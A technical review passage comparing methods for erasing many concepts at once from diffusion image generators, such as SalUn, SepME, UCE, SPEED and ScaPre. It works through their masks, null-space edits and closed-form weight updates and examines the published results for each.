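The strongest evidence that selection matters comes from Fan and colleagues' experiment with a CIFAR-10 image generator. They erased aeroplanes once with SalUn's mask and once with a random mask. With the random mask, the generator produced noise when asked for an aeroplane, and its pictures of several other classes got worse. With SalUn's mask, the other classes still looked normal. Fan and colleagues conclude that good selection is essential for image generation.

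They show this only in sample pictures, without scores, and for one erased class. They also don't report trying several random masks or searching for a better learning rate for them. Still, a difference this visible is hard to dismiss, and Habbati and colleagues make no claim about diffusion models. A classifier can satisfy its loss by moving a few boundaries between labels, but a generator has to keep producing whole pictures, so careless changes to its weights may do more damage. Li and colleagues also found that placement matters in Stable Diffusion. Making half of the whole denoising network editable ruined the pictures, while making half of cross-attention editable did not, but the number of editable weights changed along with their placement.

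Fan and colleagues' tests on classifiers don't show whether it matters which weights the mask selects, because they compared SalUn's mask with no mask but not with a random one. In tests of forgetting half of the training images, adding the mask to random labelling reduced the average gap to a retrained network from 6.65 to 2.65. A random mask of the same size might have done the same, simply by preventing half of the change.

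Even if selection is essential in a generator, a badly chosen mask does not easily explain the six-style result. The random mask in Fan and colleagues' test erased too much. It turned aeroplanes into noise, which would score as complete erasure on unlearning accuracy, and it damaged the other classes. When SalUn was applied to six styles, it erased very little and left the remaining concepts almost untouched. If cancellation had only made the mask random, the generator should have been damaged too.

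## Giving each concept its own weights

SalUn chooses one set of weights to edit for the whole list of concepts and keeps it fixed throughout training. Other methods let that set change during training, or give each concept its own edit and combine the edits at the end. If SalUn fails because concepts compete for weights or because their gradients cancel, these methods should work better on a long list.

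### A mask that follows the gradients

The changing mask of Li and colleagues starts with a warm-up, in which the program adds up each weight's gradient step by step:

$$A^{(t+1)}=A^{(t)}+g^{(t)},\qquad A^{(0)}=0.$$

The weights with the largest totals form the first mask. At each later update, the frozen weights with the largest totals replace an equal number already in the mask, so the mask's size never changes. The equations do not specify which weights to remove from the mask. The gradient $g$ comes from the same unlearning loss used for training, whereas SalUn builds its mask from one loss and trains with another.

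Compared with a fixed mask of the same size, the changing mask cut recognition of the erased classes by about 52%, whether three or ten classes were erased. If it worked by reducing competition between concepts, it should have helped more with ten. It may just be a better way to train through a mask, regardless of the number of concepts.

Part of the gain may also come from changing more weights over the whole run. If each update replaced 10% of the mask on average, ten updates could double the number of weights changed. Replacing the mask's weights at random at the same rate would show whether choosing them by gradient matters.

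Signed gradients can also cancel when they are added up. Suppose again that two concepts have gradients of +9 and −9 on the invented weight P, and +2 each on Q. If the program alternates between the concepts, P's total after ten steps is 0 and Q's is 20, so Q enters the mask and P stays frozen, as in SalUn.

The changing mask can still add P later if the conflict fades. Suppose the first concept's gradient on P then drops to +1. After twenty more steps, P's total is −80 and Q's is 60, so P can enter the mask. This assumes that the program ranks totals by absolute value. Li and colleagues' equations do not include an absolute value, and without one the program would leave out every weight with a large negative total.

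### Protecting earlier erasures

For erasure in turn, Li and colleagues add a distillation term, which trains the current model to imitate an earlier version of itself. The earlier version, or teacher, is the model saved after the previous class was erased. Each class also has a broader replacement $c_s$, such as "fish" for tench or "building" for church. The term compares the two models' noise predictions for the replacement:

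$$L_{\mathrm{reg}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon_{\mathrm{teacher}}(x_t,c_s,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_s,t)\|_2^2\big].$$

The full loss combines this term, weighted at 0.25, with one that pulls "tench" towards "fish" and another that keeps the model drawing fish properly. Li and colleagues report that erasing concepts one after another becomes unstable without the distillation term.

The term protects the erasure only indirectly, because it never uses the prompt "tench". It keeps the meaning of "fish" fixed but doesn't stop "tench" from drifting away from "fish" and back to its old meaning. Comparing the two models' predictions for the erased name would protect the erasure more directly.

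### Recomputing the mask at every step

In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) recompute the mask after every training step. When they made this change to SalUn, it needed 900 steps instead of 1,300 and did less damage to other concepts. But the run took six hours instead of two, because each step took more than four times as long.

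The paper's own method, TRuST, scores each weight by how strongly it affects the CLIP score. It needed only 60 or 100 steps, depending on the loss, and took 15 or 43 minutes. It erased ten harmful concepts, including violence, blood, guns and knives, with an unlearning accuracy (UA) of 90.6% and a retain accuracy of 97.2%. Because TRuST changes the loss as well as the mask, the modified SalUn better shows the effect of recomputing the mask, which moderately reduced the number of steps.

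### One weight change per concept

SepME, the method of Zhao and colleagues, trains a separate weight change for each concept. All the changes apply to the same weights, the keys and values of cross-attention, but each is built to leave the other concepts on the list alone. These layers multiply the encoded text of a prompt by a matrix of weights. If $c_j$ is the encoded text of concept $j$, the change $\Delta_i$ that erases concept $i$ has no effect on it when

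$$c_j\,\Delta_i=0\quad\text{for every } j\neq i.$$

SepME imposes the same condition for a blank prompt. Before training, the program computes every direction that satisfies these equations, and training then only sets how to combine them. Suppose the encoded text had just two numbers, (3, 4) for Van Gogh and (0, 5) for Picasso. A change that acts only on the first number alters the result for Van Gogh but not for Picasso. Adding together the changes for each concept erases them all, and leaving one out restores that concept, which is useful if the model's owner later obtains a licence for an artist's work.

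Each concept has its own trainable parameters, so gradients from different concepts cannot cancel, even though the resulting edits change the same weights. Concepts therefore need separate directions more than separate weights. This is another reason to doubt that when six concepts share a mask, each gets only a sixth of it.

Zhao and colleagues compared SepME with Concept Ablation (CA) on three painters. The table shows how often a classifier still recognised each painter's style.

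| Painter | SepME, erased alone | SepME, all three | CA, erased alone | CA, all three trained jointly | CA, three separate edits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 32.0% | 36.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cezanne | 18.0% | 18.0% | 3.6% | 46.4% | 14.4% |
| Picasso | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.2% | 5.2% |

SepME's edits hardly affected one another. CA's joint run, by contrast, left Cezanne's style in nearly half of the pictures, and adding up three separately trained edits worked better than training them together. Gradient interference could explain this pattern, but so could a joint run that was too short. Joint training also doesn't always weaken erasure, since another method by Zhao and colleagues, which uses SepME's loss without the separation, erased the three painters together about as well as it erased each alone.

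Separating the edits made erasure less complete, as SepME left Van Gogh's style recognisable in about a third of the pictures, while CA removed it completely. But SepME was much better at restoring a style. With only the Cezanne and Picasso edits applied, the classifier recognised Van Gogh in 95.6% of SepME's pictures, compared with 63.6% of CA's.

The list also cannot grow indefinitely. Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes a prompt as 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, and every protected prompt can rule out up to 77 of the 768 available directions. About ten prompts could use up nearly all of them, unless their encodings overlap a lot. SepME has no exact protection for concepts outside the list and relies on keeping the changes small. In a test on three object classes, whose results Li and colleagues reprint, a classifier still recognised 14.0% of pictures of the erased classes after SepME was applied,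 but only 71.0% of pictures of the kept classes. For Li and colleagues' own method, the figures were 9.3% and 90.0%.

### Deleting weights concept by concept

*Forget-It-All* (Deng, Hui and colleagues, 2026) erases concepts without training. Its mask marks the weights that respond to each concept, which are then set to zero, whereas SalUn trains the weights its mask marks. The paper calls these weights "neurons", but each one connects a single input of a layer to a single output.

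The program generates pictures and scores the weight $W_{ij}$, from input $j$ to output $i$, by

$$U_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|\cdot|\cos(X_j,Y_i)|,$$

where $X_j$ and $Y_i$ are the activity of the input and the output across the picture. A weight scores highly if it is large, its input is active and the output follows that input. The program does this for prompts with the concept, such as "a golf ball on the table", and for the same scenes without it, such as "a table". The weight's sensitivity to the concept is

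$$S_{ij}=\max(0,\;\mu_c-\mu_b-\sigma_b),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean score with the concept, and $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation without it. The program combines these values over the denoising steps, favouring weights that respond throughout, and keeps the top 0.7% to 3% as the concept's mask. It uses no gradients, so nothing can cancel, and each concept gets a full mask of its own.

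Deleting every weight that appears in any mask would remove some that the model needs for all its pictures. Deng and colleagues therefore spare any weight that appears in the masks for at least $\lceil \alpha C \rceil$ of the $C$ concepts. They set $\alpha$ to 0.6 for objects, so with ten classes they spare weights that appear in at least six masks. The table shows the effect of this rule, with CLIP scores for prompts about everyday scenes.

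| Weights spared | Number spared | Erased classes still recognised | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.6% | 28.32 |
| In at least 8 of 10 masks | 127 | 1.7% | 29.12 |
| In at least 6 | 1,348 | 1.9% | 29.46 |
| In at least 4 | 6,014 | 5.2% | 29.78 |
| Unedited model | – | 90.3% | 31.42 |

The ten masks together contained 207,571 weights. Leaving 127 of them unedited recovered about a quarter of the lost CLIP score and barely affected the erasure. About a fifth of the weights appeared in two or more masks. Independent masks this small would have only a few per cent in common, so the classes share some weights, but most of the weights were selected for only one class.

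The rule would work less well for similar concepts. If all ten were dog breeds, most of the masks would include the weights that draw dogs, and the program would spare those weights. Similarly, when Deng and colleagues erased five painters, they had to raise $\alpha$ to 0.8, because sparing weights shared by three of the five left too much of the styles behind.

The choice of layer made a large difference. Deleting weights in the second of the two feed-forward layers, which process each part of the image separately, left 1.9% of the pictures recognisable. The same procedure left 38.9% recognisable when applied to the cross-attention keys, and 73.4% when applied to the values. The choice of weights mattered less in Habbati and colleagues' classifiers, where a random mask worked as well as SalUn's. Training can suppress a class using whichever weights it is allowed to change, but deletion works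 only if the selected weights already matter to the concept.

Erasure time grows in proportion to the number of concepts, from 11 seconds for one to 339 seconds for thirty, while memory use stays near 3 GB. Another comparison by Deng and colleagues gives 86 seconds for one concept. Each new concept adds weights to delete, so the damage also grows. They could erase about 45 object classes before picture quality fell below what they considered acceptable, and they expect it to degrade further with hundreds.

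An attack could still recover the concepts after the weights were deleted. It used the edited model's gradients to search for prompts and succeeded in 61.7% of attempts, compared with 76.1% against ESD.

### Five classes or ten

Deng and colleagues ran several older methods on the same ten Imagenette classes, erasing first five of them and then all ten, each time in a single run. Their class scores make it possible to follow the same five classes in both tests. The averages below are calculated from those scores. (Deng and colleagues print an average of 22.3% for SalUn in the five-class test, but its class scores average 15.3%.)

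| Method | First five classes still recognised, five erased | Same five, all ten erased | Kept classes recognised in the five-class test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.3% | 86.3% | 94.3% |
| Forget-It-All | 2.1% | 0.8% | 76.4% |
| UCE | 5.5% | 8.4% | 72.9% |
| SalUn | 15.3% | 29.3% | 77.4% |
| ESD | 26.6% | 38.5% | 72.2% |
| SPM | 37.0% | 40.2% | 76.8% |
| CA | 41.1% | 47.5% | 78.1% |
| MACE | 58.5% | 69.8% | 78.2% |

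Every method that trains with gradients erased the five classes less well when five more were added. SalUn declined the most, by 14 points, but ESD declined by 12 without a saliency mask, so a mask is not necessary for this decline. Dilution would explain it if the training runs were not lengthened in proportion to the list. UCE and Forget-It-All, which do not train with gradients, changed much less. Every method damaged the classes it was meant to keep. Even MACE, which left most pictures of the erased classes recognisable, lost 16 points on the classes it was meant to keep.

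SalUn's decline was also uneven. Recognition of tenches rose from 43% to 92% and of cassette players from 17% to 34%, while the other three classes changed by less than four percentage points. A general shortage of editable weights should have affected more classes.

The class scores also help show whether SalUn erased the classes together or in turn in Li and colleagues' tests, which was unclear. For all ten classes, SalUn's scores in the two papers are within two points of each other, including the odd combination of 92% for tenches and about 1% for English springers. The papers share five authors, who almost certainly ran SalUn the same way in both, and Deng and colleagues state that they erased the classes simultaneously. SalUn can therefore erase most of ten objects in one run with one mask (a UA of about 77%), so a general limit of masks is unlikely to explain its 11% on six styles.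 Deng and colleagues left SalUn out of their test on five painters, so there is no second result for styles.

### Small modules for each concept

SPM and MACE freeze the original weights during training and train a small module for each concept, which adds a low-rank change to a weight matrix. In the simplest case, rank one, the change is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. A 1,280 by 768 matrix has 983,040 weights, but a rank-one change to it has only 2,048 numbers to train. SPM uses rank-one modules. MACE uses a more general form called LoRA, edits the cross-attention weights with a formula, and merges the modules into the model.

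The gradients of separately trained modules cannot cancel each other, but the modules can still interfere once they are combined. Going from five erased classes to ten worsened SPM's erasure by only 3 points and MACE's by 11. This fits with merging causing some of the problem, though neither method erased the classes well to begin with. After all ten were erased, the classifier still recognised 47% of the pictures from SPM's model and 78% from MACE's.

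These figures come from rivals and may understate how well the methods can work. In *Unstable Unlearning*, MACE left under 5% of pictures recognisable even after erasing a hundred celebrities. MACE's results also vary between closely related studies. Parachutes remained recognisable in 16% of pictures in Li and colleagues' ten-class test and 90% in Deng and colleagues', most likely because the settings differed.

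Training separate modules can also take a lot of compute. Deng and colleagues measured 21.2 GPU-hours for one concept with SPM and 1.9 with MACE, compared with 0.02 for their own method. If each concept takes the same time, ten would take 212 hours on one GPU with SPM and 19 with MACE, although an operator could train the modules in parallel. A new request requires training only the new module.

### Editing different blocks

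*Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to choose where to edit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name, such as nudity or a cartoon style. The autoencoders covered four cross-attention blocks of SDXL-Turbo, a newer and faster version of Stable Diffusion.

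Their method compares how active each feature is on prompts with and without the concept, and picks the block containing the feature most specific to the concept. It multiplies the concept's features by a negative number, between −5 and −9, and converts the result back into an output for that block. It then trains the block to produce this corrected output for the concept and its normal output for other prompts, so the finished model doesn't need the autoencoder. Training changes the whole block, which holds 13.6% of the denoising network's weights, so the precision comes from the training target rather than from limiting how many weights change.

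Nudity and Van Gogh's style fell in different blocks, so Xiahou and colleagues erased each separately and put both edited blocks into one model. Church and parachute fell in the same block, so they erased church first and then trained the edited block again to erase parachute.

| Concept | Where edited | UA, erased alone | UA, both erased | FID, alone | FID, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Separate block | 98.0% | 98.4% | 89.8 | 106.1 |
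| Van Gogh | Separate block | 92.4% | 92.8% | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| Church | Shared block | 80.0% | 64.0% | 47.1 | 66.6 |
| Parachute | Shared block | 40.0% | 42.0% | 50.6 | 66.6 |

The edits in separate blocks did not weaken each other's erasure, but the church partly reappeared after the second edit to the shared block. Picture quality fell in both cases, so separating the edits protects the erasures better than it protects the rest of the model.

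The church may have returned because the edits shared a block or because they were made one after the other. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, since only the shared edits were made in sequence. An earlier erasure can weaken during later training wherever the edits are, as Abstractionism did on UnlearnCanvas. Training church and parachute separately from the original block and adding the two changes would help separate the explanations. The drop may also be partly chance. Every score for church and parachute is a multiple of 2%, which suggests fifty pictures per test, so the fall from 80% to 64% would be eight pictures. The model drew a parachute in more than half of the pictures, with or without the church edit, although Xiahou and colleagues describe both objects as still effectively suppressed.

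The autoencoder had found eight features for church and nine for parachute, with none in common. Training on the second set still changed weights that the first erasure relied on, so using separate features was evidently not enough to stop the erasures from interfering. Only four blocks were available, too few to give every concept on a long list its own, and nudity, church and parachute all fell in the same one.

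## Erasing many concepts without a gradient mask

Giving each concept its own weights or blocks only partly prevents interference. Two other families of methods use no gradient mask. One trains the network towards a different target, and the other calculates new cross-attention weights with a formula. Without a mask, opposing gradients can't freeze an important weight, and no threshold limits how many weights may change. But erased and kept concepts still share weights, so erasing some can still conflict with preserving others.

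### Training towards the blank prompt

MiM-MU, the method of Cheng and colleagues, starts from the images that the edited model will produce. For each image $x$, the probability $p(c\mid x)$ that an ideal classifier finds the erased concept $c$ in it should be close to zero. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(c\mid x)=p(c)\,\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}.$$

The factor $p(c)$ doesn't depend on the image, so training has to shrink the ratio. The logarithm of the ratio measures how much information the prompt and the image share, and "MiM" stands for minimising this mutual information. The logarithm is zero when the image is equally likely with or without the prompt.

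The original model can estimate this quantity. The better a diffusion model predicts the noise in a picture, the more probable the picture is under that model. Comparing its errors with and without the prompt therefore gives the logarithm of the ratio. On average over images of the concept, the comparison reduces to

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\|_2^2\big],$$

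added up over all noise levels. It measures how far the prompt moves the original model's prediction.

Minimising this directly would require gradients through two networks, the edited one that makes the image and the original one that judges it. Cheng and colleagues avoid that cost by choosing the final output in advance. It should have nothing to do with $c$ but otherwise stay as close as possible to what the model used to produce. They argue that the best choice is the original model's output with no prompt at all, which gives the objective

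$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x_0,t,\epsilon}\big[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\|_2^2\big],$$

where the images $x_0$ show the concept. After training, the words "Van Gogh" should affect a picture no more than a blank prompt does.

MiM-MU's target is the same as ESD's with $\eta$ set to zero, which is the prediction the model already makes for a blank prompt. MiM-MU can be expected to do less damage, partly because it doesn't push past that prediction as ESD does, and partly because its target stays fixed, unlike SDD's. When Cheng and colleagues used SDD to erase the object "Flame" and the style Abstractionism, accuracy on the kept concepts fell quickly during training.

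The argument that the blank prediction is the closest possible replacement is weaker. In the standard result, the blank output is closest to the outputs for all prompts on average, and the distance is measured in the opposite direction from the paper's. For a single concept, something else may be closer. If the concept is cats, a picture of a dog is probably a closer replacement than an average picture. The objective also has no term for other prompts, so it relies on changes to the shared weights having little effect on them.

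On single UnlearnCanvas concepts, MiM-MU erased less well than SalUn but produced better pictures. Its unlearning accuracy (UA) was 80% for styles and 81% for objects, compared with 86% and 87% for SalUn. Its in-domain retain accuracy (IRA) was higher than SalUn's for styles (94% vs. 90%) but lower for objects (91% vs. 96%). MiM-MU had the better FID, at 49 compared with 61 for SalUn.

Cheng and colleagues also tested SalUn and MiM-MU on prompts for everyday scenes from outside UnlearnCanvas. FID was 37.3 for the unedited model, 49.7 after SalUn and 34.4 after MiM-MU. They suggest that MiM-MU undid some of the harm from tuning the model on stylised pictures. If so, the edit improved these scenes but also changed pictures unrelated to the erased concept.

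### The cost for related concepts

Cheng and colleagues criticise methods that use retained data to repair the damage from erasure, because this repairs only the concepts included in that data. To test this, they erased classes from three datasets of closely related dog breeds, flowers and bird species (CUB-200). SalUn also trained on pictures of neighbouring classes, but not on the other concepts in the test, while MiM-MU trained on neither.

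| Dataset | Method | UA | Neighbouring classes retained | Other concepts retained | FID, neighbours | FID, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | SalUn | 95.83% | 35.83% | 65.61% | 108.2 | 54.1 |
| Dogs | MiM-MU | 100.00% | 37.50% | 70.00% | 92.5 | 42.4 |
| Flowers | SalUn | 66.67% | 44.17% | 67.81% | 131.8 | 64.9 |
| Flowers | MiM-MU | 100.00% | 43.33% | 68.54% | 131.0 | 58.5 |
| Birds | SalUn | 91.67% | 78.33% | 68.30% | 52.6 | 42.0 |
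| Birds | MiM-MU | 95.83% | 47.50% | 67.42% | 56.6 | 16.3 |

On birds, MiM-MU kept 47.50% of the neighbouring classes and SalUn kept 78.33%. The scores for neighbours are all multiples of 1/120, which suggests 120 pictures per test. The gap would then be 37 pictures, too many to explain by chance. Many bird species differ only in small markings, so an edit that removes one species can easily degrade similar ones unless its objective protects them.

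Training on the neighbours did not always help, though. SalUn retained the neighbouring dogs and flowers no better than MiM-MU did. The table has no scores for the unedited model, so some of the low scores may reflect breeds that the model could not draw recognisably even before editing.

Cheng and colleagues also overstate MiM-MU's lead by describing its FID as better for both neighbours and other concepts on every dataset, when it was worse for neighbouring birds. They accept that related concepts remain a problem and propose, but have not tested, splitting the mutual information into a part unique to each concept and a part that several concepts share.

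When MiM-MU erased six styles together, it again removed them almost completely, and most of the damage was to the remaining styles. Removing the gradient mask solved the incomplete erasure, but erasing concepts still interfered with related ones.

### Calculating the new weights

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, which needs no training steps. UCE edits the weight matrices that produce the keys and values in each cross-attention layer. The keys determine which parts of the image respond to a word, and the values determine what the word adds there. Each key or value is a weight matrix multiplied by an embedding $c$, the encoded text, so the edit becomes a problem in linear algebra.

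Let $W_0$ be an original matrix and $W$ its replacement. Each concept $c_i$ in the erase list $E$ gets a substitute with embedding $a_i$, such as "art" for the painter Kelly McKernan. Each concept $c_j$ in the keep list $P$ should produce the same output as before. UCE minimises the squared errors on both lists:

$$\min_W\;\sum_{i\in E}\|Wc_i-W_0a_i\|^2+\sum_{j\in P}\|Wc_j-W_0c_j\|^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero and solving for $W$ gives

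$$W=\Big(\sum_{i\in E}W_0a_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{j\in P}W_0c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The second bracket is invertible only if the embeddings span the input space. *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains that adding another term to the objective guarantees that the inverse exists and also helps preserve other concepts.

In their own tests of UCE, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased all ten Imagenette classes together. A classifier then recognised the classes in only 4.0% of pictures, and the CLIP score on everyday scenes fell slightly, from 31.32 to 31.02. The researchers also used one edit to erase artists, remove nudity and balance the gender of people in pictures of professions. This edit balanced gender nearly as well as a separate edit did and reduced nudity somewhat more.

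The artist experiment used a list of 1,000 artists, of whom some were erased and the rest were put on the keep list. The table shows how this affected pictures of everyday scenes. LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how different two pictures look, in this case the outputs of the original and edited models.

| Artists erased | Artists kept | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31.32 | – | 14.5 |
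| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 0.05 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 0.22 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.1 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 | 72.4 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 0.47 | 85.5 |

Image quality held up with as many as about a hundred artists erased, but had collapsed by five hundred. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. But the list of artists to preserve shrank as the list to erase grew, so the table can't show whether erasing more artists or preserving fewer caused the collapse.

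The formula suggests another explanation. If all 1,000 artists are mapped to "art" and the keep list is empty, the first bracket is a single column multiplied by a single row, so $W$ has rank one. Every prompt would then produce the same output pattern, differing only in strength. The further term in the objective weakens this effect, but a long erase list with one substitute still pushes $W$ toward rank one.

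### How many demands one matrix can meet

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, each embedding has 768 numbers, so each row of $W$ has 768 unknowns. Each concept on either list adds one equation for each row. If the embeddings are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, $W$ can satisfy the equations for up to 768 concepts exactly.

After that, every further embedding must be a weighted sum of earlier ones. If $c=2c_1-c_2$, for example, then $Wc=2Wc_1-Wc_2$, so the first two outputs determine the third. The matrix can match all three targets only if the third target is the same weighted sum of the first two. Otherwise UCE spreads the error over all the outputs.

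Keeping concepts uses the same degrees of freedom as erasing them. With 768 independent embeddings on the keep list, the only exact solution is $W=W_0$, which erases nothing. The list of 1,000 artists was already longer than 768. The original matrix preserves every artist exactly, so a long keep list causes no error by itself, but errors arise when the edit also has to change many outputs.

Well before the limit, similar embeddings can make an edit expensive. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ have length 1 and cosine $\rho$, and suppose the weight change $\Delta$ has to alter their outputs by $u_1$ and $u_2$. Subtracting one demand from the other gives $\Delta(c_1-c_2)=u_1-u_2$. The difference $c_1-c_2$ has length $\sqrt{2-2\rho}$, so

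$$\|\Delta\|\;\ge\;\frac{\|u_1-u_2\|}{\sqrt{2-2\rho}} .$$

The denominator is 1.41 for orthogonal embeddings and 0.45 for embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.9. The smallest edit that produces the same difference between the two changes is therefore 3.2 times as large for the similar pair.

An example with two-dimensional embeddings shows this. Both pairs have $c_1=(1,0)$, with $c_2=(0,1)$ in the orthogonal pair and $c_2=(0.9,\,0.44)$ in the similar one. The table gives the length of the edit to one row of the matrix.

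| Change wanted for the two concepts | Orthogonal pair | Cosine 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 1.41 | 4.47 | 3.2 |
| +1 and 0 (erase one, keep the other) | 1.00 | 2.29 | 2.3 |
| +1 and +1 | 1.41 | 1.03 | 0.7 |

In the first case, the edit for the similar pair is $(1,\,-4.36)$. This edit also greatly changes the output for any other prompt whose embedding has a large second number, although neither demand involves that prompt. In the last case, similarity makes the edit smaller, because one change serves both concepts. Similar concepts are therefore hard to handle when they need different changes, such as when one bird species must be erased and a similar one kept.

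Closed-form methods have a counterpart to gradient interference. Conflicting requirements produce either errors or large weight changes, even though the formula has no training steps and therefore no gradients to cancel. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes these methods as efficient but uneven in how well they isolate a target from unrelated features.

### Null-space and orthogonal edits

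*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) contrasts edits that merely encourage preservation with edits whose structure enforces it. UCE encourages it, since a small error on a kept concept is acceptable if it buys a large gain elsewhere. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, allow no such exchange. They require

$$\Delta c_j=0\quad\text{for every kept concept } j,$$

which SepME also demands of the other concepts on its erase list. The directions that satisfy this equation form the null space of the kept embeddings. SPEED calculates the null space and projects the edit onto it. If $C_0$ holds the kept embeddings, the number of directions left for editing is

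$$768-\mathrm{rank}(C_0).$$

A keep list of 300 independent embeddings leaves 468 directions, and one of 768 leaves none.

The two sums in UCE's objective can both reach zero when the embeddings are independent, so those sums alone don't always leave some error on the kept concepts, contrary to another claim by Li, Wang and colleagues. Some error does remain when the list has too many concepts to satisfy at once, or when the objective also penalises the size of the edit.

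Even with the null-space constraint, erasing a concept similar to a kept one requires a larger edit. If the two have a cosine of 0.9, only 44% of the erased concept's length lies in the permitted directions, so the edit must be 2.3 times as large, as in the second row of the table above. The constraint protects the kept concepts on the list, but the larger edit affects concepts that nobody listed.

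A longer keep list protects more concepts but leaves less room for the edit. Earlier null-space methods made room by treating weakly used directions as empty, which damaged the concepts that used them. SPEED instead shortens the list by calculating an edit with no protection, measuring how far it would move each kept concept, and dropping the concepts that would move less than average. It then adds slightly altered copies of the remaining concepts to cover the space around them, and exactly preserves the blank prompt and the marker that begins every prompt.

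When Li, Wang and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with the basic null-space method, the average FID for four other painters was 50.4. Protecting the blank prompt and the marker reduced it to 48.2, then shortening the list of protected concepts to 38.0, and adding the altered copies to 29.4. Protecting fewer concepts did less damage to the other painters' styles, as we would expect if the full list had left too little room for the edit.

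They then erased up to a hundred celebrities at once. FID in the next table compares everyday scenes before and after the edit.

| Method | Erased people still recognised, 100 erased | Other people recognised, 10 erased | 50 erased | 100 erased | FID, 10 erased | FID, 100 erased | Seconds for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 90.2% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | – | – | – |
| SPEED | 5.9% | 89.1% | 88.5% | 85.5% | 30.0 | 45.0 | 5 |
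| MACE | 4.8% | 87.7% | 84.3% | 80.2% | 37.3 | 50.4 | 1,736 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 71.2% | 31.9% | 20.9% | 83.8 | 185.5 | 2 |
| CA | 42.9% | 77.9% | 75.4% | 58.8% | 42.1 | 235.3 | 9,000 |

SPEED is the clearest example so far of erasing a hundred concepts without ruining the model. The damage still grew as it erased more people, with FID rising from 30 to 45. The null-space condition covers only the listed embeddings, and everyday scenes contain many things that aren't on the list.

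UCE ruined the model when erasing fifty people, but in UCE's own tests the model still worked after it erased a hundred artists. Fifty names take up only fifty of the 768 dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions is an unlikely cause. More likely causes are overlap between the names' embeddings and a difference in the keep lists, since UCE's own test protected 900 artists while erasing a hundred.

*HOSE* applies a similar projection with a different strictness in each part of the network. In its tests, the projection only reduced interference with other concepts, although the paper describes it as eliminating that interference. Erasing the tench still lowered detections of churches and of cassette players by 11 percentage points each. *HOSE* erased objects one at a time and tested only one pair of concepts together, nudity and violence, so its benefit for long lists of concepts is expected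 but untested.

On that pair, HOSE damaged ordinary pictures less than SPEED but did not erase more. A detector counted 560 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 116 after HOSE and 109 after SPEED. FID on everyday scenes was 32.6 for the original model, 34.9 after HOSE and 37.8 after SPEED.

The experiment meant to isolate what each part of HOSE contributes is hard to interpret. The scores for HOSE without its two main features are identical to UCE's, and those for HOSE without layer-by-layer strictness are identical to SPEED's. Both sets of scores appear to come from those earlier methods, which also differ from HOSE in other ways.

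HOSE treats a direction as free for editing if the kept concepts use it less than a set threshold. Moving from the strictest threshold to the loosest in every layer reduced the number of body parts detected from 178 to 54, but raised FID from 31.3 to 40.3. Allowing more directions increased both erasure and damage, much as a larger edit budget did for SalUn. A null-space method also has an edit budget, measured in directions instead of weights.

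### Damping the overlaps

ScaPre, which Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Many, Forget Right*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, is a closed-form method designed for long lists. It does not forbid any direction. It charges more for weights in directions that many erased concepts share, and for weights in output channels that reveal whether a concept is present. (A channel is one row of the matrix.)

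The charge on directions comes from the matrix $A=\lambda I+S+R$. The first part keeps the calculation stable. The second adds up $cc^{\top}$ over all the words in the prompts for the erased concepts, so a direction that many of them use gets a large entry. For $R$, ScaPre finds the separate directions along which the erased embeddings vary. It multiplies the strength $\sigma$ of each one by a factor that shrinks as $\sigma$ grows:

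$$\tilde\sigma=\big(1-\mathrm{sigmoid}(\sigma)\big)\,\sigma .$$

For two embeddings with a cosine of 0.9, the direction they share has a strength of 1.38, and the direction in which they differ has a strength of 0.32. If each prompt is a single word, $S$ puts a penalty of 1.9 on the shared direction and 0.1 on the other. $R$ adds 0.28 and 0.13. Nearly all the damping of the shared direction therefore comes from $S$, while $R$ makes the two penalties less unequal. The formula halves weak directions, although Deng, Li and colleagues describe $R$ as leaving them nearly intact.

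The charge on channels uses mutual information again, this time between a channel and a concept. ScaPre feeds in prompts with and without the concept and records whether the channel's output $z$ passes a threshold. With $y$ marking whether the concept was present, the score of channel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{MI}_i=\sum_{y}p_i(y)\sum_{z}p_i(z\mid y)\,\log\frac{p_i(z\mid y)}{p_i(z)} .$$

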